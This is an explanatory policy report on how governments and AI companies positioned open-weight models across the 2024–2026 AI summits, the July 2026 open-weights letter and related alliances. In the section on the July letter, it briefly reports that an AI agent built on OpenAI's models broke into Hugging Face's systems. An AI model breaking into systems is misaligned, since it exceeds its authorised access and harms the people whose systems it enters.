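Mistral does not seem to have explained the omission, so any explanation is a guess. It may not regard its models as frontier AI, in which case the commitments would not cover them, but it promised to publish a framework and could have said so there. Arthur Mensch's view that application makers should be responsible for safety might also explain a lack of enthusiasm.

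### Meta and Mistral on the EU's code of practice

The two companies took opposite positions on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Mistral said that month that it would sign. Meta refused, though it still had to comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

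The code is more specific than the Seoul commitments. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the code's safety chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess, reduce and report risks throughout a model's life. METR quotes a rule that they must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also base the decision to release a model on whether its risks are acceptable.

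Meta published the framework it had promised at Seoul and rejected the European code, while Mistral accepted the code and did not publish a framework. The code requires signatories to write a safety framework and show it to the EU's AI Office, but does not always require them to publish it. Mistral may therefore have an unpublished framework. That would be better than having none, but Mistral promised at Seoul to publish one.

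Meta objected more to a detailed code tied to a law than to a document it could write and revise itself. Signing the code had obvious commercial value for Mistral, a European company that sells to European businesses and governments. These choices do not divide the companies simply into supporters and opponents of safety rules.

### The other open-weight signatories

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of the 20 signatories have published a framework. The table shows the status, as of December 2025, of the signatories best known for open-weight models.

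| Signatory | Open-weight models | Signed | Framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama, Muse Glimmer | May 2024 | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 and others | May 2024 | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon | May 2024 | No |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | GLM | May 2024 | No |
| IBM | Granite | May 2024 | No, only a summary of its existing governance |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Later | Yes |
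| MiniMax | MiniMax | Later | No |
| 01.AI | Yi | Later | No |

Nvidia published its framework late, and an earlier copy of METR's list still had it among the companies without one. Google and OpenAI have also published frameworks. Both release some open-weight models but keep their leading models closed.

METR listed six signatories with no framework, five of which are in the table. The sixth is Inflection AI. Open-weight developers have therefore kept this promise less often than closed ones, but openness may not be the cause, since Meta and Nvidia have published both weights and frameworks. Three of the five open-weight developers without one are Chinese, and Chinese companies have made similar promises under a separate set of commitments at home. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no framework and thought the company largely deferred to its government's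 rules. Most of the five are also much smaller than Google or Microsoft and have fewer people to write such a document.

### Would the pledges fit Hugging Face?

Hugging Face was not among the 16 original signatories that AGORA lists, or the four companies that joined later. There is no public evidence that the British or South Korean government asked it to sign, or that it refused.

The commitments would have been a poor fit for a company that hosts other people's models. Signatories promise to "develop and deploy" their own frontier models safely, but a host cannot assess other people's models during training or halt their development. The promise to protect unreleased weights would cover files that customers store privately, but not the public downloads that are the main reason people worry about open release.

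A host has some control over what it distributes. It could require developers to submit test results with very capable models, make users apply for access to some of them, and remove models found to be dangerous. The Seoul text is written for developers and includes none of these measures, and no comparable pledge covers the websites where most people get open models.

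## Why was open source more prominent at the Paris summit?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments signed a declaration that favoured open AI models, and the French hosts promoted two new organisations that support open tools. Advocates of openness had helped to organise the summit. They were already holding official preparatory meetings two months before the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a powerful open-weight model, in January 2025. France also wanted to build up its AI industry, including Mistral. These explanations are compatible, but each accounts for some parts of the summit better than others.

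### The declaration

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) bases the signatories' work on science, policy standards, and solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". It also calls for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and aims to encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration.

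This went further than Bletchley Park, where governments had apparently taken no position on open models and the chair had listed them only as a subject for later debate. But the commitment was weak. The signatories did not explain whether an "open AI model" had to be strictly open source or only needed downloadable weights. The words about countries' frameworks also left each signatory free to restrict open models under its own laws, for example by banning the release of dangerous weights. Even the "open" in the list of adjectives may refer to who takes part in AI, since the signatories also called the summit's own approach open.

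Hugging Face was the only company to sign the declaration. It is number 71 of 73 on the French president's list, which consists mostly of countries, with some international bodies, research institutes and associations. The list includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which is among the 58 countries on the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada. Mistral, Meta and Mozilla are not on the list. The declaration placed no duties on companies, so signing committed Hugging Face to little.

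### Current AI and ROOST

Current AI, the foundation for public datasets and open-source tools, started with $400 million from the French government, several charitable foundations, Google, Salesforce and others. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists three planned areas of work: widening access to data in fields such as health and education, promoting open standards and tools, and supporting auditing and public involvement. The foundation could do this without anyone publishing the weights of a frontier model.

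Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face were among 11 business leaders who signed an open letter supporting Current AI. Two days before the launch, Kahn (2025) reported in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* that the signatories wanted public datasets and incentives to develop small AI models. Small models are cheaper to run and less likely than frontier models to have the dangerous abilities that worried officials at Bletchley Park.

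Wildeford, who criticised most of the summit, thought Current AI was clearly a good thing and that its funding might grow to more than $2 billion. But its initial funding was equal to only about 0.4 per cent of the €109 billion of AI investment that President Macron announced, which was mainly for computing infrastructure. Open source was therefore more prominent in the speeches than in the spending, since data centres can train and run closed models as easily as open ones.

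ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that develops free software for keeping online services safe. Camille François, the first signatory of the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, became its president. François writes in *Launching ROOST* that it began with about $28 million. Its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, the game company Roblox and the chat service Discord. Hugging Face and Mozilla joined as launch partners.

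Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reports that the fund's first tools would help services find, review and report images of child sexual abuse. Large companies have built their own systems for this, but small ones often cannot. The social network Bluesky estimated that matching an established platform's protections would take hundreds of tools and millions of dollars. Discord had another reason to join, having once lost access to Smyte, an outside safety service. A company that holds a copy of open software can keep using it if the supplier closes or changes hands.

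Amanda Brock of OpenUK considered ROOST's free tools essential and contrasted them with the European Union's "cumbersome and complex AI Act", according to Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025). The tools make it cheaper for companies to protect their users but, unlike a law, can't require them to do so.

ROOST publishes safety software, which is much less controversial than publishing model weights. OpenAI could therefore help found it without changing its view that its leading models should stay closed.

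### Who spoke for openness in Paris?

Mensch appeared on stage shortly after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose company keeps its best models closed. Pichai had just warned that the biggest risk might be missing out. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Mensch urging Europe and the rest of the world to adopt AI faster. In that passage, he was therefore arguing for AI in general, and open models were only part of what his company sold.

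Two political leaders defended openness more directly. Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, called for open-source systems to increase trust, reduce bias and spread the technology more widely. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, described collaborative, open-source solutions as part of a distinctively European approach.

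Hugging Face mostly took part as a partner. It signed the declaration and supported Current AI and ROOST. According to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition (2025), it and Mistral were also founding members of a coalition on AI's environmental effects.

Meta was less visible. Fortune (2025) mentions that its executives attended, but Meta did not sign the declaration and is not on the partner lists of Current AI, ROOST or the environmental coalition. If Meta had been the main force behind the summit's interest in openness, it would probably be on at least one of those lists. But it may have preferred to lobby in private.

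### Did the advocates help to organise the summit?

The order of events helps in judging why openness became more prominent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Anne Bouverot, later the French president's envoy for the summit, signs the Joint Statement |
| 19 November 2024 | Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, San Francisco |
| December 2024 | Workshop on openness, Paris |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
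| 5–6 February 2025 | EU governments endorse the text of the declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |

Other organisers besides Bouverot had ties to the openness campaign. Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman, sat on the summit's steering committee. Martin Tisné, another of the summit's envoys, founded Current AI, and his organisation AI Collaborative helped fund both Current AI and ROOST.

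In 2023, the campaigners wrote an open letter to a summit that others were running. By 2025, some of them could propose events, invite speakers and recommend projects to the French president. The clearest result was ROOST. François thanked Macron and his team for making it "a key outcome" of the summit, and thanked Bouverot, Tisné and the other envoys for hosting the launch. François may have been generous to the hosts, but ROOST did have a place on the official programme.

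The evidence is weaker for the declaration. Bouverot and Baker had an opportunity to promote its wording on open models, but no public document shows that either did. Bouverot had signed the Joint Statement, but that committed her to little, since its signatories disagreed about how developers should release models. The declaration also had to satisfy governments as different as China, Brazil and Germany, any of which might have had its own reasons to favour open models.

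### Did the preparatory meetings supply an agenda?

Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening on the eve of a meeting of the world's government AI safety institutes. The French government's summit team co-sponsored it, and France's minister for AI gave the closing remarks, according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*. More than 45 people attended, including France's national coordinator for AI, a senior adviser to the American AI Safety Institute, and staff from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind.

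Twelve of the participants had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. The meeting then produced a research agenda on five subjects:

- how the public and affected communities could help to design safety systems;
- better filters for harmful content;
- safety tools for people who build applications with open models;
- the risks of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf;
- harms missing from existing definitions of safety.

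François, Péran and colleagues write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) that the agenda "informed relevant parts" of the summit. They do not specify which parts, and because they wrote the agenda, they have a reason to think it mattered.

The summit's results only partly match the agenda. The agenda's third subject closely matches ROOST, which François and her colleagues were developing at Columbia and had been discussing with Google DeepMind staff since the Convening. But the declaration does not mention content filters or AI agents, and its support for "open AI models" is too general to trace to a research agenda about tools.

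A second workshop took place in Paris that December. The École normale supérieure hosted it and was one of its four organisers, according to Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025). Bouverot had listed that university as her affiliation when she signed the Joint Statement.

The French government co-sponsored the Convening, so it was probably already interested in openness. The meetings may have turned that interest into specific projects more than they created it.

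### Did France want to help Mistral?

France had an obvious commercial interest in presenting open source favourably. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists Mistral and Hugging Face among the country's AI "champions" and counts more than 1,000 French AI start-ups that had raised money. When Macron praised Current AI, he said it would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" and diversify the market. This is fairly direct evidence that he saw Current AI, an organisation for open tools, partly as industrial policy.

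Open models suit France because its companies and researchers can build on them without depending on American suppliers. They suit India and many other countries that have no company on the scale of OpenAI or Google for the same reason. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The AI Action Summit* described the summit's main result as a new group of countries, Europe and much of the rest of the world, "built around open source". That reads a lot into a declaration with one phrase about open models, but it suggests that France did not have to persuade reluctant partners.

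Helping Mistral was not the same as promoting openness, though. The company had kept the weights of Mistral Large private in early 2024 and would have benefited from investment and public contracts whether or not it published its models. If France had wanted only to help Mistral, it would not have needed Current AI or ROOST.

This interest predated 2025. Jean-Noël Barrot had signed the Joint Statement in 2023 as France's digital minister. Britain had designed the first summit around frontier risks, but France was now the host and could choose a theme closer to its own economic interests.

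The organisers also left out a subject that would have embarrassed Mistral. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and Mistral had not done so. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the programme included no follow-up on that promise. The omission is consistent with a wish to protect Mistral, but it also spared every other late company and could equally reflect a general loss of interest in safety frameworks.

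### How much did DeepSeek change?

DeepSeek's R1 changed the argument because it performed close to the best closed models and anyone could download it. In 2023, most of the experts the British government consulted expected open models to stay behind those of the leading laboratories because training cost too much. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Rob Reich, a senior fellow at the university's institute for human-centred AI, described DeepSeek as reaching frontier performance "at a fraction of the cost".

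The release of R1 helped openness advocates by suggesting that a company outside the small group of American leaders could compete with them and give its model away. It also weakened the case for restricting release in one country, because users could download a similar model from another.

People worried about severe risks could draw the opposite lesson. If an open model can come this close to the frontier, dangerous abilities might spread soon after a leading laboratory develops them, before governments have agreed on what level of risk is too high. Reich also concluded that DeepSeek's success disproved the claim that safety advocacy only protects large companies. He did not explain why, but he may have meant that large companies evidently had little protection from a cheap rival, so people who still worried about safety must have had some other reason.

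DeepSeek's release of R1 cannot explain the preparations, which began before it. *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) announced the convening on 18 November 2024 as part of the official "road" to the summit, and the Paris workshop followed in December. ROOST had funders and partners by early February, which would have been difficult to arrange in the three weeks after R1's release.

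The declaration's wording on open models is harder to date. It appears in a copy from 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and did not change before the summit. EU governments had finished voting to endorse the text on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The speeches in Paris therefore did not produce the wording, but a drafter could have added it in late January, after R1 appeared. An earlier draft would show whether that happened.

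Reich attributed the change in Paris to French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek. He compared DeepSeek to a flash flood and said it drew more attention to competition between countries. His account fits the dates, because openness was already on the programme when R1 came out, and R1 probably made officials and journalists take openness more seriously than they would have in December.

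### What did Vance say about safety and large companies?

The American vice-president, JD Vance, opened his speech by saying that he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a year ago". He later said that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety" (quoted in MacCarthy, 2025, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*).

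Vance also suggested that demands for safety rules served large technology companies. Yann LeCun had made a similar accusation in 2023. In this view, a costly rule may remove a big company's smaller competitors because they cannot afford the lawyers and testing teams that it can.

Wildeford agreed with Vance that excessive regulation was a problem, especially in Europe, but rejected this part of the speech. He pointed out that large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Both claims can be partly true, because a company may oppose most rules and still support one that would hurt a rival. But Vance's claim was too general, since it would make every safety proposal suspect, including those from academics with nothing to sell.

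Vance was only a partial ally for the openness campaign. Reich, MacCarthy and Wildeford all discuss his speech, and none reports that he promised to support open source. According to Wildeford, Vance wanted other countries to choose American technology and wanted to protect American AI and chips from theft, but many of the governments that favoured open models hoped to depend less on American companies. The United States also refused to sign the declaration that endorsed those models.

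Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason. A spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

### Did the summit neglect severe risks?

Baker's assessment for Mozilla was favourable, though she had helped to steer the Paris summit herself. She wrote that open source had been framed as a risk at Bletchley Park, while in Paris there was growing recognition that openness was essential to safety and not merely compatible with it. Her account of Bletchley Park is too simple, since British officials had listed benefits of open source as well as risks.

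The declaration supports only part of what she wrote. It lists "open" and "safe" together, so governments evidently thought the two were compatible, but it does not state that openness makes AI safer. Modi came closer to that view when he connected open source with trust and less bias, but neither has much to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

Wildeford criticised the Paris text for dropping the Bletchley Declaration's warnings about deliberate misuse and losing control of AI. The text's paragraph on safety praises the earlier summits, "notes" the companies' commitments, and names only one specific danger, the threat to the integrity of information. Wildeford also complained that the organisers had moved the International AI Safety Report to a side event. RUSI describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

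Other observers also saw a move away from safety. Reich thought the summit had reduced it to "an afterthought". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found that attention had moved "almost exclusively" to competition, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* described a shift from safety to AI adoption. Reich listed the open-source movement among the causes, alongside French ambition and DeepSeek.

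MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was glad to hear less about human extinction, which he considered speculative and a distraction. But he wanted governments to keep testing whether models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. MacCarthy welcomed the change because the new name matched that testing, while Reich saw it as a sign that governments were turning away from safety.

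The critics seem right about the declaration and the main programme, though safety had not disappeared from the Paris summit. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford institute, was impressed by the depth of safety research at the side events, which she thought dealt seriously with present-day harms. Wildeford himself welcomed France's new institute for evaluating AI, but he worried that it was a joint programme of existing organisations with no new funding.

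### Did more openness require less attention to safety?

The Columbia research agenda and ROOST are useful test cases, because their supporters wanted openness and safety together.

François and colleagues gave practical reasons why openness can help. Some standard ways of measuring a safety filter require the probabilities behind its answers, which the closed services they examined did not provide. Developers who control their own copy of a model also avoid unexpected updates that could break their safeguards. François and colleagues also quoted the US government's cybersecurity agency, which argued that open security tools help defenders more than they do harm, because attackers will often obtain such tools anyway.

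They also acknowledged problems. They found no open benchmark that tested models specifically for child safety. Most existing filters compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they miss newly generated ones. Many tools for other kinds of harmful content worked mainly in English and only on text. They also warned that an agent's actions can be harmless individually but dangerous together, as when a series of innocent steps produces an illegal drug.

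This is serious safety work, and it covers harms that the Bletchley papers discussed much less. But the group concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and mostly excluded determined, experienced attackers. It admitted that this focus "left important risks and known harms unaddressed".

A company that builds a homework assistant for children with an open-weight model could use ROOST's tools to detect abuse, and the agenda's research might lead to a filter that works in the children's own language. But someone who downloads the same model to plan an attack would leave the filter off. The group's survey of tools did include a method for making built-in safeguards harder to remove, but it found that most training methods against jailbreaks were still research projects. The agenda and ROOST therefore make open models safer for people who want to use them responsibly,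 but developers still cannot recall published weights.

So the French organisers could promote openness and safety at the same time, but the kind of safety they promoted did not replace work on severe risks. They could have included that work too, since the summit week had nearly 100 events and a session on the companies' safety frameworks would not have made any model less open. Reich also thought openness and safety were compatible. He called ROOST the "bright spot" of the summit because it combined them, and regretted that this seemed radical in Paris.

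Wildeford wanted tests for dangerous abilities, clear thresholds and plans for responding when a model crosses one. Meta, which still favoured open release, had published a framework with all three a week before the summit. Wildeford did not ask that developers be able to withdraw released models, a duty that would have forced a choice between safety and open release.

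## How did the sides line up at the Delhi summit and afterwards?

The declaration that governments issued at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 has one approving sentence about open-source applications and nothing about publishing model weights. The companies' new pledges were about other subjects. The main dispute moved to Washington. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter against restricting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google later signed it, but Anthropic did not. By then, people on both sides were arguing about competition with China as well as safety.

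### What did the governments write at Delhi?

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has a sentence on openness in a passage about economic growth. Governments agreed that "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems spread and adapt to new uses. This is weaker than the Paris declaration, in which governments wrote of "focusing on open AI models". An application is the software people use, and its code can be open even if it sends every request to a closed model, so the Delhi sentence, read literally, does not endorse publishing weights.

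Governments did not warn against publishing weights, either. In the passage on security, they supported voluntary industry measures and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", and agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already contains the sentence on open source word for word, so the speeches at Delhi did not produce it. Only earlier drafts could show who proposed it and whether anyone had asked for something stronger.

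The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the Delhi text, as did China. The embassy's list has 89 countries and organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, says the non-binding approach made it easier for so many countries to join, but the Paris declaration was non-binding too. Britain had complained in Paris that governments were not dealing with hard questions about national security. The Delhi text does not mention national security, so that concern cannot explain why Britain changed its mind.

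Governments also acknowledged several voluntary projects for sharing resources. The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI for other countries to copy, and the Trusted AI Commons gathers security tools, benchmarks and advice. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to "foundational AI resources". That phrase could include open models, but the declaration does not define it.

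India's own, more concrete example was AIKosh, a national platform for sharing AI resources. According to PIB (2026), the Indian government's press office, the platform held 7,541 datasets and 273 AI models in February 2026. It had recorded 26,000 downloads by December 2025, far fewer than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets in a month.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as moving from existential risk at Bletchley Park to the real-world effects of AI at Delhi. This shift may help explain why open models received so little attention, since much of the argument about them had been a reaction to the focus on severe risk. But the French organisers had also played down severe risk, and they still promoted open source.

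### What did the companies promise?

On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which he presented as part of a strategy of "democratisation, scale, and sovereignty", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The Asia Group names 11 signatories: Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian developer Cohere and four Indian developers. Mistral and Hugging Face are not on the list, which may be incomplete.

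The companies voluntarily promised to study how people use their AI systems and to publish anonymised totals by the next summit, so that governments and researchers can see how AI affects jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve testing of AI systems in different languages and cultures, especially those of poorer countries.

Neither Delhi promise concerns severe risk. At Seoul, companies had agreed to set risk thresholds, to withhold any model that they could not keep below them, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Neither The Asia Group nor *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports anything similar from Delhi. A company could therefore keep both Delhi promises while publishing the weights of a model that helps people make weapons. A company that had signed the Seoul commitments would still break them by doing so, because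 the Delhi promises did not replace them. Neither account mentions a new deadline for companies such as Mistral that had missed the first one.

The promise to publish usage data is easier to keep with a closed model. OpenAI can count the requests that reach its service, but Meta cannot see what someone does with a downloaded copy of Llama. Meta could count downloads or survey users, but it would still miss much of the private use. Governments may therefore learn more from the published figures about closed models than about open ones.

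Open models are better suited to the promise on languages, since anyone with the weights can test and fine-tune a model in their own language. The Asia Group reports that Cohere's research arm launched open-weight models at the summit that cover more than 70 languages and are designed to run on people's own devices.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were "any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. His institute campaigns on such risks, but the declaration supports his claim.

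### What did speakers mean by sovereignty?

Openness advocates at Delhi talked mostly about control. In his keynote, Arthur Mensch of Mistral argued that every government, hospital and public institution that runs AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He considered depending on a supplier that could withdraw its service at any moment an unacceptable risk. Mark Surman of Mozilla told Nolan that he had seen "real hunger" for AI that was "open-source, sovereign, and culturally tailored".

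The American government soon provided an example of the risk Mensch described. Shivam reports that a Commerce Department export-control directive restricted access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 30 June. A similar order could not have switched off copies of an open-weight model that customers already had. But those customers would still need computers to run it, and according to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

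Yoshua Bengio, who had disagreed with Yann LeCun in 2023 about how dangerous AI was, shared some of this concern. He said countries without a trustworthy partner should prepare a "Plan B", and that no country should be able to dominate the others through technology. He did not say the plan had to involve open weights.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, used the word "sovereignty" to support a different policy. He said that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, and that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. The United States wanted other countries to adopt American technology and build their own services on it. By his definition, a health ministry that buys an American closed model and adapts it might count as sovereign. Mensch would presumably disagree, because the supplier could still turn the model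 off.

China, which has the strongest open-weight developers, was hardly represented. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

### What did the July 2026 letter argue?

By the summer of 2026, American officials were discussing whether to restrict open-weight models. In July, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Shivam notes that the incident became part of the discussion even though the models were apparently closed. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X.

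The signatories began with the open-source software of the 1980s, which they credited with supporting most of today's internet. They then made an economic case for open weights:

- A start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
- Competing developers can adapt the same model, which lowers prices and spreads the gains.
- Customers can keep their own data and are not tied to one supplier.

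The signatories also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accepted that a developer loses control of the weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". This is more specific than the 2023 Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which acknowledged risks but did not address irreversible release.

They answered that prohibition would be wrong because attackers already use advanced AI, so those defending computer networks need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and practise their responses. Closed models can also fail or suffer a breach without outsiders noticing, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

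The argument that open weights help defenders is plausible for cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw can often repair it. It applies less well to biological weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen do not provide a vaccine. A developer could also give defenders access without publishing the weights.

The signatories' position on regulation is less clear. They wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions". If officials must wait until a model has caused harm, they will be too late to prevent its release. But if a convincing test before release counts as a demonstration, the letter is compatible with the Seoul commitments. The signatories argued at length against a ban, the easiest restriction to criticise, but officials could require such tests without prohibiting open weights.

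They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defended distillation (using one model's outputs to train or improve another) as a normal engineering technique, and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

### How had the alliances changed since 2023?

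The first signatories of the 2026 letter included Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which had all sided with openness in 2023. Others, such as Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Palantir, were large suppliers to businesses and governments. The letter appealed to American leadership. Its signatories were organisations, most of them companies, whereas those of the Joint Statement had been individuals, including researchers who criticised the technology industry and wanted more oversight of it.

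OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that all three led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Within ten days, OpenAI and Google had signed, so that explanation no longer fitted them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists them among more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. Amazon and EleutherAI had also signed.

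OpenAI and Google could support the letter without giving up much, because it contained no request to publish more models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had warned in 2023 about AI systems spreading to bad actors. He now wrote that an open and secure ecosystem was important and pointed to more than 300 million downloads of Google's Gemma models, according to Shivam. The two statements are compatible if he thinks Gemma is safe to publish but Google's best models are not.

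Nvidia had a commercial interest in open-weight models because, as Shepard (2026) notes, their wider use would increase sales of its chips. Unlike OpenAI, Nvidia profits when companies run models on their own computers, whoever trained them.

The table shows how the main companies' choices differed across the four initiatives. "Not listed" means the company does not appear in the available lists, which may be incomplete.

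| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Delhi commitments, 2026 | Open-weights letter, 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | Signed | First signatory | Not listed |
| Mistral | Signed | Not listed | First signatory | Not listed |
| Hugging Face | Did not sign | Not listed | First signatory | Joined |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | First signatory | Joined |
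| Nvidia | Signed later | Not listed | First signatory | Joined |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed later | Did not join |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed later | Did not join |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not join |

Mistral's signature is a little surprising. Mensch had told the Delhi summit that countries should not depend on foreign suppliers, and five months later his French company signed a letter about American leadership. Open weights would serve both goals to some extent. If a French hospital downloads an American model, that adds to American influence, but the hospital can keep using the model if relations between the two countries worsen.

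The Open Source Initiative is not on Microsoft's list, although its executive director signed the Joint Statement in 2023. Judging by the text, the old dispute over labels does not appear to be the reason, because the letter refers to "open weights" and does not present such models as fully open source.

### What is the Open Secure AI Alliance?

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies. Members develop and share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity, so joining requires more than agreeing with a statement. Shivam lists some of the first contributions:

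- Nvidia supplied software for monitoring and controlling AI agents.
- Microsoft supplied tools in which several agents look for bugs.
- Hugging Face supplied a safer file format for storing models.
- IBM and Red Hat contributed work on checking that nobody has tampered with a software update.

These tools protect the computers and networks around a model. For example, a company could use Hugging Face's file format to make sure that a downloaded model contains no hidden malicious code. Like ROOST's tools, the format would not stop someone from asking the model to help with an attack.

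Google and OpenAI did not join. Shivam concludes that companies were making two different demands under the name of open AI: that governments should not restrict open-weight models as a category, and that companies should contribute to a shared defence. The distinction is useful, but staying out does not prove that Google and OpenAI were unwilling to share safety tools, since both had been founding partners of ROOST. They may have had doubts about an alliance led by Nvidia, or preferred to do the work elsewhere.

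### Why did Anthropic refuse to sign?

Anthropic supported neither the letter nor the alliance. Shivam says this was because it disputed the claim that openness inherently favours defenders and was in a long-running dispute over distillation.

Its view on defenders directly answers the letter and is reasonable, because attackers get the same model. The type of attack and how quickly defenders act probably determine whether openness helps attackers or defenders more.

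Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic complains that a rival doing this on a huge scale can cheaply reproduce some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Developers had made the open model Alpaca in a similar way, on a much smaller scale.

Its most detailed accusation was against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In a letter to the US Senate Banking Committee on 10 June, Anthropic alleged that operators associated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which a busy person could match, so spreading the exchanges over many accounts may have made them harder to notice. Alibaba denied the allegations.

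In the other direction, developers reportedly found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes identified itself as Qwen in Chinese-language tests. Some people took this as a sign that the model had absorbed Qwen's outputs, but Anthropic did not accept it as proof. A model might also learn such a phrase from ordinary web pages.

Anthropic and the letter's signatories partly agreed on distillation. The signatories accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns", which would probably include using fraudulent accounts. The two sides differed more in emphasis, as the signatories feared that officials would restrict a useful technique, while Anthropic feared that rivals would use it to strip away safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to object to cheaper copies of Claude.

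Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter did not commit it to supporting a ban on open-weight models. A company could oppose a ban and still reject the letter's safety claims, or want stronger action against distillation than the signatories proposed.

### How did Chinese open models change the argument?

Chinese companies had become the leading publishers of open-weight models. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, found in November 2025 that China had about 20 laboratories releasing good open models and the United States had a similar number. But many of the American laboratories released smaller models under more restrictive licences, so their work had much less impact.

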